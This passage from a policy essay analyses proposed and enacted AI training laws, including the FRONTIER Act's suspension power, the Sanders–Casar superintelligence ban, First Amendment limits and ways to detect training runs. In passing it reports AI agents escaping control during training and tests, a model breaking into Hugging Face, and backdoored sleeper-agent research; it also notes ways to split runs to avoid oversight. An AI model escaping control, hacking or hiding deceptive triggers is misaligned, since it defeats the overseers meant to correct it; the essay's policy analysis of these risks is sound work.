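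The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. These companies must retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The organisation must report at least every six months. If a model's new abilities make its last favourable report out of date, the organisation has seven days to submit another. This deadline is the closest the bill comes to a duty that begins when someone discovers a dangerous capability, and it covers only the largest companies.

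A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that has spent billions but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, where it would not need a framework or an audit and would have no explicit duty to guard its weights. Because it never deploys anything, it would only have to report incidents. Congress could easily fix this by letting high spending alone put a developer in a higher tier.

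The compute threshold may also become outdated. Officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation, dangerous models could fall below 10^26, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is broader than its tiers. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon in a way that public sources do not, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition therefore includes risks from storing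 a model, even if the developer never deploys it.

### The power to stop a run

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to every tier. The Secretary could stop a training run, or allow it to continue only with particular safeguards or for particular purposes.

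The procedure begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary decision that the risk exists. The Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. After the order, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it by making a new finding.

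A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issued a final one. A training run could therefore sit idle for about six weeks before a judge reviewed the reasons, and if the provisional order lapsed, a judge might never review them. Some delay is reasonable in an emergency, but six weeks is a long time to leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

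The civil penalty for ignoring an order is up to $10 million for each day of violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years. No other part of the bill carries a prison sentence. A developer that trained a dangerous model by accident and stopped when told to would have committed no crime.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, but the catastrophe need not be, so the definition could cover a model that is already risky even if no attack is expected soon. A court might require more urgency, because otherwise "imminent" would add very little. Under that narrower reading, the Secretary could act once a model had begun to escape, but perhaps not while its weights were stored on a badly protected server.

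Storage is also a problem because section 8 does not list it among the activities that the Secretary may suspend, even though it appears in the definition of catastrophic risk. The Secretary could forbid further development until the developer secured its weights, which would put strong pressure on a company that was still working on the model. But a company that had finished work on the model and only stored it could argue that there was nothing to suspend. The section also gives no express power to order a developer to delete weights or move them somewhere safer.

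The bill may also not cover unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A model halfway through its first training run may meet neither condition, so the developer could argue that the Secretary has no power over it yet. The Secretary would answer that Congress included "development" for a reason, and a court would probably be reluctant to give that word no effect. Still, if Congress wants a power to stop training, it should define frontier models to clearly include those in training and in storage.

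The bill deals better with modified copies and derived models. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order on one model also covers any model the developer makes by altering its weights, and any later model trained largely on its outputs. A developer could not escape an order by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it.

Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would conflict with the proposal to let the Homeland Security secretary shut down dangerous systems. Congress would have to choose one or draft the two to be compatible.

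The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require developers to contain their models during training. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such a requirement after the Hugging Face incident and was pushing for a committee session on the bill in September. This would matter more than most amendments because OpenAI's agents broke their limits during training as well as in tests.

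Congress has not passed the bill. It has supporters in both parties, and five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). But House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is not yet clear what kind of AI law they will pursue, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

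### Bills that wait for deployment

Other members of Congress have kept the traditional approach of tying duties to a model's release. The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. A company that broke the rule would first get seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. If it did not, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available.

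Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no compute threshold. It covers a model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and any model that someone "could" modify to do so. This definition can include small but dangerous models that a compute threshold could miss. But it leaves a company to judge whether its model qualifies, at least until the expert board that the bill creates has worked out how to test for such abilities.

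The 21 days of government testing could find dangers that the company missed, but they never begin for a model that the company never sells. The rule might also slightly increase the risk of theft if the NSA received its own copy of the weights, although the agency probably guards its computers better than most companies do. Under the bill, an expert board would recommend ways to assess employees who have access to models still in development, but developers would be free to ignore the recommendations.

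The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It would bar companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they had taken part, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed this bill or Warner's.

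The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework under which some developers can share models with the government before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Lau and colleagues call this approach self-policing. The accord covers more than deployment, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

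### From notice to permission

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licence, it does not need government approval, so the government learns who is training large models but makes no decision about any training run. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least a billion dollars on AI.

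Safety cases, the structured documentation that OpenAI wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, would be a much more demanding requirement. If an authority had to accept them before a run could continue, they would amount to a licence for each run.

Requiring approval for training runs and granting a power like section 8 could lead to the same decision, but they differ when nobody is sure whether a run is dangerous. Section 8 lets training continue unless the Secretary can produce adequate evidence of danger, while an approval rule stops it unless the developer can produce adequate evidence of safety. A company whose tests were inconclusive, as OpenAI's were for Astra in early August, could keep training under section 8 but would have to wait under an approval rule.

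The choice between requiring approval and relying on the emergency power depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Waiting a month for more tests costs the developer money and may delay useful products, while continuing for a month with poor containment could let a model escape. The emergency power is probably enough for an ordinary run under tested safeguards. The case for requiring approval is stronger when a run follows a serious warning, such as an earlier escape or a test result just below a dangerous threshold.

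In his November 2026 plan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for several of these measures at once: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The proposed wait applies to internal use, so a developer could finish training the model but not yet use it for research. If a company finished such a model on March 1, it could not use it to build a successor until some time between April 30 and May 30. If AI help lets a developer make a year's progress in six months, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, the wait would take up a third to a half of that time. It would give outsiders a chance to test the model, but its effect would depend on what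 counts as "much stronger", since a company could otherwise reach the same point in several smaller steps.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by enforcing rules that keep out their competitors. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wrote in September that Trump was foolish to think no regulation was needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the solution.

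This objection is strong against parts of the plan. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and if it helped to write the standards, they might resemble what it already does. The objection is weaker against the 60-to-90-day wait, which would hurt the leading company most and give the others time to catch up. A government power to block training could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. Legislators could reduce the danger by exempting small developers, keeping company staff off the body that decides, and publishing the reasons for its decisions. Anthropic might benefit from its proposals, which is a reason to check them carefully but does not show that they are wrong.

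Florida sought a similar result without waiting for Congress when it tried in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If it succeeded, OpenAI would need independently checked safeguards before beginning its next model, while its competitors would not. That is an odd way to set national policy on training, and a general statute would be fairer. Some legislators would prohibit certain systems outright rather than require permission, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

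### Federal override of state rules

Congress may also decide whether states can regulate training at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding them by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. By the start of December 2026 Congress had not done so.

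The recent proposals treat training as a national matter and leave deployment largely to the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act developed. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while preserving state laws on how companies offer and use them. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many laws don't fall clearly into one category. For example, a state chatbot rule might apply when a company offers a chatbot to the public, but require the company to change how it trains the model.

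The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI, as long as they imposed no substantive duties on developers over training, testing or release.

A state might still be able to require developers to guard their weights, because a security duty is not disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Oddly, it could not require an outside audit to check that they had done so. A state licence for training would almost certainly be blocked.

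There is a good argument for one national rule, since a training run may use data centres in several states and writing three similar reports adds little safety. But the argument holds only if the federal rule is at least as strong as the state rules it replaces. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on thefts and escapes, but it lacks the June draft's protection for employees who report violations. Overriding state laws would also prevent useful experiments like those of New York and Illinois, which adopted a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

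### The measures compared

No enacted law in the table penalises a developer simply for training a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer can break these laws by failing to give notice, publish a plan, guard a model or report an incident. The British offence on AI image tools comes closer to penalising training itself, but it depends on what someone made the model for.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duty | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
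|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Crossing 10^25 operations, or knowing the model will, if the company places models on the European market | Notify within two weeks; test, secure and report incidents | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | Starting to train above 10^26 operations | Report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
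| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with outside audits | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Passed by the legislature; awaiting signature in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Planning or conducting a run above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Report runs, security and test results | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |
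| California SB 1047 | Preparing to train above 10^26 operations at a cost over $100 million | Security, shutdown ability and a safety protocol before training | Civil penalties | Vetoed September 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act | Starting to train above 10^26 operations | Report incidents; frameworks and audits for larger developers; obey suspension orders | Up to $1 million a day; for breaking an order, up to $10 million a day, and prison if wilful | Introduced July 2026; not enacted |
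| Secure A.I. Development Act | Introducing a model into commerce | Give the NSA access 21 days before | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced 2026; not enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Deploying a model above 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
| Amodei's plan | Risky training, and using a much stronger model to build the next | Assessments, outside testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Government could block the training | Proposed November 2026 |

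## Bans on building or possessing, and the problem of overbreadth

The laws on large models in California and Europe let developers train any model if they meet certain conditions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would make some models illegal to build or keep. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human abilities in general. The bill is a good example for examining how a ban would work because it covers possession and internal use as well as deployment.

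### What the bill forbids

The bill described in Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, has two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, and the second covers one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

Sponsors Sanders and Casar first proposed a wider definition. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Dropping "match" matters because AI that matches people may already exist. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the plan, and the company's president suggested that the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders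 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning.

The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "precursor characteristic". It defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Del Schlangen's November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason quotes one, an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and identifies hacking as another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sponsors' summary also mentions ignoring shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities that officials would have to see removed.

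A separate rule would immediately pause development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A model with 111 billion weights reaches that figure after training on about 15 trillion pieces of text. A company that reached the threshold would have to stop work, whereas in Europe it must send a notice. According to Stan, the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

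The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones and carry up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also proposed punishing anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules and imposing a "corporate death penalty" on companies, which normally means dissolving them. They described the prison term as similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The federal ban on private atomic weapons is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years, but very few people could break it by accident.

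### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. He has compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a pandemic. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own appetite for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes supporting statements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, the engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

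The argument for banning development is strongest for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asks how governments should respond if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%, and proposes a treaty that could postpone such systems for decades. No regulator would license a power station with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who accepts a figure close to that has good reason to support restrictions on training, because a system able to overpower humanity might act before its developer deploys it. People who think the figure is far too high would need other reasons to support those restrictions.

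The bill also covers precursors because a ban on superintelligence alone could come too late. A lawyer's 2025 essay, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, points out that if a law defines the forbidden system by an outcome such as extinction, a violation can't be proved until that outcome has occurred, when no one would be left to enforce the law. The essay argues that legislators should instead ban specific earlier capabilities, such as autonomous replication or systematic deception, with exact thresholds and strict liability. It predicts that if they rely on compute caps, company lawyers will find legal ways around them, as multinationals do with taxes.

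The essay's model is nuclear law, with its figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. These examples support thresholds better than a ban. Inspectors use the first two figures to judge roughly how much missing material could make a bomb, and nobody is imprisoned merely because a country's plutonium stock passes 8 kilograms. The third figure comes from an export-control arrangement.

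The bill follows half of this advice by targeting capabilities that come before a disaster, but it sets no numerical thresholds for them, so a developer cannot tell how much help with weapons counts as uplift.

### Whether today's models would be illegal

Reason argues that the bill would ban AI that companies already sell. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, stated that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. He concedes that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

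He is surely right about hacking, since one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was already on sale to the public. His point about research is less certain. A court might hold that a system automates "the process" only if it can do the whole job, and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. "Greatly" is also hard to apply. The low end of METR's range was 1.1 times the earlier pace, which hardly anyone would call a great acceleration.

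The sponsors could answer that they mean to stop the current models. Sanders said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes." But Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. If the ban on precursors is as broad as it appears, it would make those breakthroughs harder, because the models most useful to medical researchers can often also write and run code that breaks into computers.

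The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI, and so on. This narrower bill would avoid banning hacking tools and deceptive chatbots, but it would depend on the precursor that is hardest to define. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

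### Vagueness, overbreadth and disproportion

Someone who calls the bill "too broad" may mean that it is vague (people cannot tell what it bans), overbroad (it bans harmless work), or disproportionate (the penalty exceeds the wrong). A ban on every model trained with more than 10^25 operations would be clear but would cover harmless models. A ban on "unacceptably dangerous" models would cover no harmless ones if courts applied it perfectly, but developers would have to guess what it covered.

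Vagueness is a problem even for the pause, which sets an exact limit. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit, might be complying with the pause or, in the words of the summary, attempting to "circumvent" it. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply to the general complaint about vagueness, which is that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof that a system is superintelligent may come too late. This is a good argument for a regulator who can tell a company in advance whether it is complying, but a poor one for imprisoning people who guess wrong.

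The precursors are overbroad because some of them describe ordinary software. A poker program that bluffs well has the capacity to deceive humans, and a spam filter that adjusts itself after each mistake arguably modifies its own functions. A court would try to avoid applying the ban to such programs, and prosecutors would probably ignore them. But if the ban depends on prosecutors' restraint, people can't be sure whether they are breaking the law. The word "fund" widens the ban further. An investor who knows that a company's model can hack might be at risk, although complicity law would not usually cover such an investment.

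The bill's penalties could be disproportionate. An engineer who recklessly helped to build a model that could hack might face 20 years in prison, even if the model never left the company's servers. The federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter, which covers many reckless killings, is eight years. Judges need not impose the 20-year maximum, and ABC News reports that it applies "in some cases". Twenty years would be lenient for someone who knowingly built a machine to overthrow humanity, but the same bill threatens people whose conduct is far less serious.

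### Husak's limits

The legal philosopher Douglas Husak, in *Overcriminalization* (2008), proposes four limits on offences that punish people for creating a risk of harm. The risk must be substantial. The ban must make the harm less likely. The state must be entitled to punish someone who caused the harm deliberately. Finally, the offender must be culpable for the harm the law is meant to prevent, and intending to do the forbidden act is not enough to establish this.

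A ban on superintelligence meets the first limit if the sponsors are even roughly right about the danger. A ban on precursors meets it for some systems but not others. A model that can design a pathogen creates a substantial risk if its weights are badly guarded, but the poker program creates none.

Whether the ban would make the harm less likely depends partly on other countries. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If American companies stopped and a less careful foreign company built the same system a year later, the ban would only have delayed the disaster. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, but President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A domestic ban could still reduce the risk of accidents and thefts at American companies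 in the meantime.

Husak's third limit is easy to meet for a ban aimed at mass killing but hard for one aimed at deception, because most lies are legal and a free country could not punish them all. The state therefore cannot ban a system simply because it may deceive people. It would have to identify a kind of deception it could punish directly, such as fraud, or show that deception helps a system escape human control.

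The bill does worst on culpability. A researcher may be reckless about whether her model can speed up AI research without being reckless about human extinction, which she may think impossible. Under Husak's test, prosecutors would have to prove that she consciously disregarded a serious risk of the catastrophe itself. Supporters of the ban could object that this would spare the most complacent people in the industry from prison, and it would, but Husak's limits apply only to criminal punishment, so a regulator could still order her company to stop.

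### Four hard cases

*A safety team trains a dangerous model to study it.* In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert hidden flaws when told it was 2024. They wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception, and it largely did not. That result helps people decide how far to trust such training. Under the bill, however, the team would have deliberately developed a system with the capacity to deceive humans. Requiring a higher level of fault would not help, because the team intended the trait that the bill forbids, so it needs an exemption.

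Suppose a university laboratory trains a model with a billion weights on 100 billion pieces of biological data to predict how proteins behave. The training takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, nearly 17,000 times less than the threshold for the pause. But the ban on precursors applies to "any" system with a listed trait, according to Reason, and a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. Exempting all small models would be simple but dangerous, because small biological models are among the most likely to give this kind of help. It would be better to exempt small models from the pause and judge biological ones by testing what they can do.

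A company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to hack, and someone abroad fine-tunes it until it does. The person who modified it has plainly developed a banned system, but American police may never find him. The company still has only the original. The wording on easy modification in the sponsors' early summary would make the original illegal if a modified copy could reach superintelligence, along with every downloaded copy. Extending that wording to precursors would make criminals of thousands of people who had changed nothing. It is fairer to judge the company on what it did before release, when it could still have withheld the weights. It could itself have fine-tuned the model for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to see what others were likely to achieve.

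*A company's model improves more than anyone expected.* A company trains a model to write better software, and a test halfway through training shows that it can also break into well-protected systems. If nobody had good reason to expect this, the company was not reckless in developing the model, but it now knowingly possesses a banned system. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so the sponsors evidently expect some companies to hold such models for a time. A company that asked for this supervision would be admitting to a crime unless the law gave it a grace period, like the week or so that a hospital laboratory has to deal with an unexpected pathogen. Even with a grace period, removing the capability may be impractical, because fixing security flaws takes largely the same skills as exploiting them.

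### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process forbids the federal government to punish people under a law that is too vague. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing statute that depended on whether an earlier crime involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been applying it by imagining a typical version of each crime and estimating how risky that version was. The court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

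The phrase "greatly accelerate" would probably survive under this reasoning, because a jury could examine an existing model. A charge that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would be more vulnerable, because jurors would have to imagine machines that nobody has built. That danger is smaller if courts treat the six listed traits as the whole definition.

Developers might also argue that the First Amendment protects their models as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. They start with the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed with him that software can be speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case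 left no binding precedent, and courts since then have considered how functional a program's role is.

Weights seem closer to object code, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study them is arguably communicating something, but a court might uphold the law anyway. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

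Training is harder to classify. Running chips for three months is conduct, but so is running a printing press, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper on First Amendment grounds. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use language models to write. A ban on all capable chatbots could therefore raise a serious free-speech question, while a ban on models that can hack hospitals would raise a much smaller one because hacking has nothing to do with opinions.

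The method of control also matters. Courts are usually very hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for models that has proper procedural safeguards, even if models count as speech. They are more doubtful about classifying AI research as secret, as the government does with some nuclear science. To do that, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A law that stops a university from training a model would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than one that stops it from publishing a paper on how to train one.

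Under the First Amendment's overbreadth doctrine, a court may strike down an entire statute that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its legitimate uses. The doctrine will not help most developers if training and weights are not speech. The Constitution lets Congress pass many laws that are overbroad in the ordinary sense, so legislators have to fix that fault themselves.

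Companies with expensive models might claim compensation for lost property, but precedent is against them. In Mugler v. Kansas (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on making alcohol even though it left a brewery worth very little. A company that already had a charter would have a stronger claim to a hearing before losing it. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and from when. They also warn that American agencies may make rules too slowly for AI. Most statutes let an industry keep operating while agencies write the rules, but this bill would keep the industry closed in the meantime.

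### Repairing a ban

Legislators could narrow the bill with a research licence, a purpose test, a safe harbour, or civil penalties in place of criminal ones. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish anyone who meets stated conditions, such as containing a model and reporting it within days. The repairs would affect the hard cases differently:

| Case | Research licence | Purpose test | Safe harbour | Civil penalties only |
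|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Protects it, after a wait | Protects it | Protects it if it contains the model | Work remains illegal |
| University | Protects it, if it can afford the paperwork | Protects it | Protects it if it can meet the conditions | Work remains illegal |
| Public weights | Little help, since downloaders will not apply | Protects the company, but not a malicious modifier | Protects a company that tested for modification | Hard to collect from anonymous modifiers |
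| Unexpected improvement | No help unless the company already had one | Protects it, even if it is careless afterwards | Protects it if it secures and reports the model | Makes an honest report less frightening |

A licence suits the safety team best, because the team plans its work and can describe it in advance, but licensing can cause delays. American scientists who study heroin or LSD need a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration, and many have complained that the process discourages research. AI safety teams often need to study a new model within weeks, so a standing licence for an institution, with a short notice for each experiment, would serve them better than repeated applications. People outside the big companies should also be eligible, because they may be the only ones willing to publish embarrassing results.

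A purpose test removes nearly all the overbreadth, but also most of what the sponsors want, because no leading company trains models in order to destroy humanity and so none would be guilty. The test is still right for the most serious crimes. Someone who fine-tunes a model in order to kill people deserves a long sentence, and ordinary researchers need not fear that charge.

For companies, a safe harbour is more promising because it depends on what they do after they find the dangerous capability. A company that left its weights on an unprotected server before the test should not qualify. Filing reports should not be enough to let a company keep a dangerous model indefinitely, so the authority would need power to order further restrictions.

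Civil penalties make punishment less disproportionate, but they don't fix a vague or overbroad ban, under which people could still be fined for harmless work. They can also be too weak, because large companies will treat fines as a cost of doing business, according to the lawyer's essay. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, which is meant to avoid this. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, which would ruin a university but might not stop a company that expected to earn billions. A penalty tied to revenue would treat the two more equally. An order to stop, with prison for people who defy it, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

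ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence but "monitor and restrict" its precursors. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, has introduced the bill, but it is unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Separating superintelligence from its precursors is better than the American approach. The developer of a model that can hack would face inspections and security duties, which are tolerable even if the model turns out to be harmless. Congress could reserve prison for people who knowingly build a system able to overpower humanity, train a model for mass killing, or defy an order to stop. This would meet the request for "a more measured approach" from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised Sanders and Casar but declined to endorse their ban.

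Even a well-drafted safe harbour gives a company little reason to report its model if nobody else is likely to discover it.

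## Detecting training runs and enforcing duties on them

An authority's chance of discovering an unreported training run depends mostly on the run's size. If an AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. Someone who fine-tunes a public model to design a pathogen might need only 10^21 operations, which one server with eight of these chips could finish in under four days.

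If chips rent for $2 an hour, the large run costs about $139 million and the fine-tune about $1,400. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the large run draws about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. The server draws about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators can track large pretraining runs by the chips and energy they require. Chip sellers, power companies and cloud companies have records of such a run. Nothing in those records would draw attention to the man's server.

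### What each tool can miss

Self-reporting is the cheapest tool, because a developer already knows how much computation it has used. But the authority learns only what the developer chooses to report. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the state apparently got the figure only after it began investigating.

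Cloud companies can check who their large customers are and what they plan to train. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required such checks. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can often distinguish training from ordinary use by how constantly the chips exchange data. It usually can't see what the model is learning. A customer could also split a run among several providers, though this tends to slow training. Customer checks don't help with developers that own their data centres. A four-day job on one server is also hard to detect because it looks like thousands of harmless jobs.

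Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare its logs with its power use and test the model themselves, but they first need to know which data centres to visit. According to Caputo, Executive Order 14110 had a threshold for data centres as well as for models. The data centre threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum. If the chips in the example could in theory do 10^15 operations per second, a data centre would need 100,000 of them to meet the threshold, and the example's data centre, with 29,000 chips, would have fallen below it.

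A secure counter on a chip could log how many operations the chip has done, and an inspector could compare the total with the runs its owner has declared. A chip could also help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. These records would show that someone had done a lot of computing but not that the result was dangerous. Most chips already in data centres were not designed to resist tampering by their owners, so these methods would take years to become reliable.

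Employees may know about a secret run when nobody outside the company does. SB 53 prohibits developers from silencing "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A technician who notices an undeclared run would probably not qualify, although California's general law protects workers who report illegal conduct. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Widening it again would cost the state very little, but whistleblower protections would not help detect a run by someone working alone, who has no colleagues to report it.

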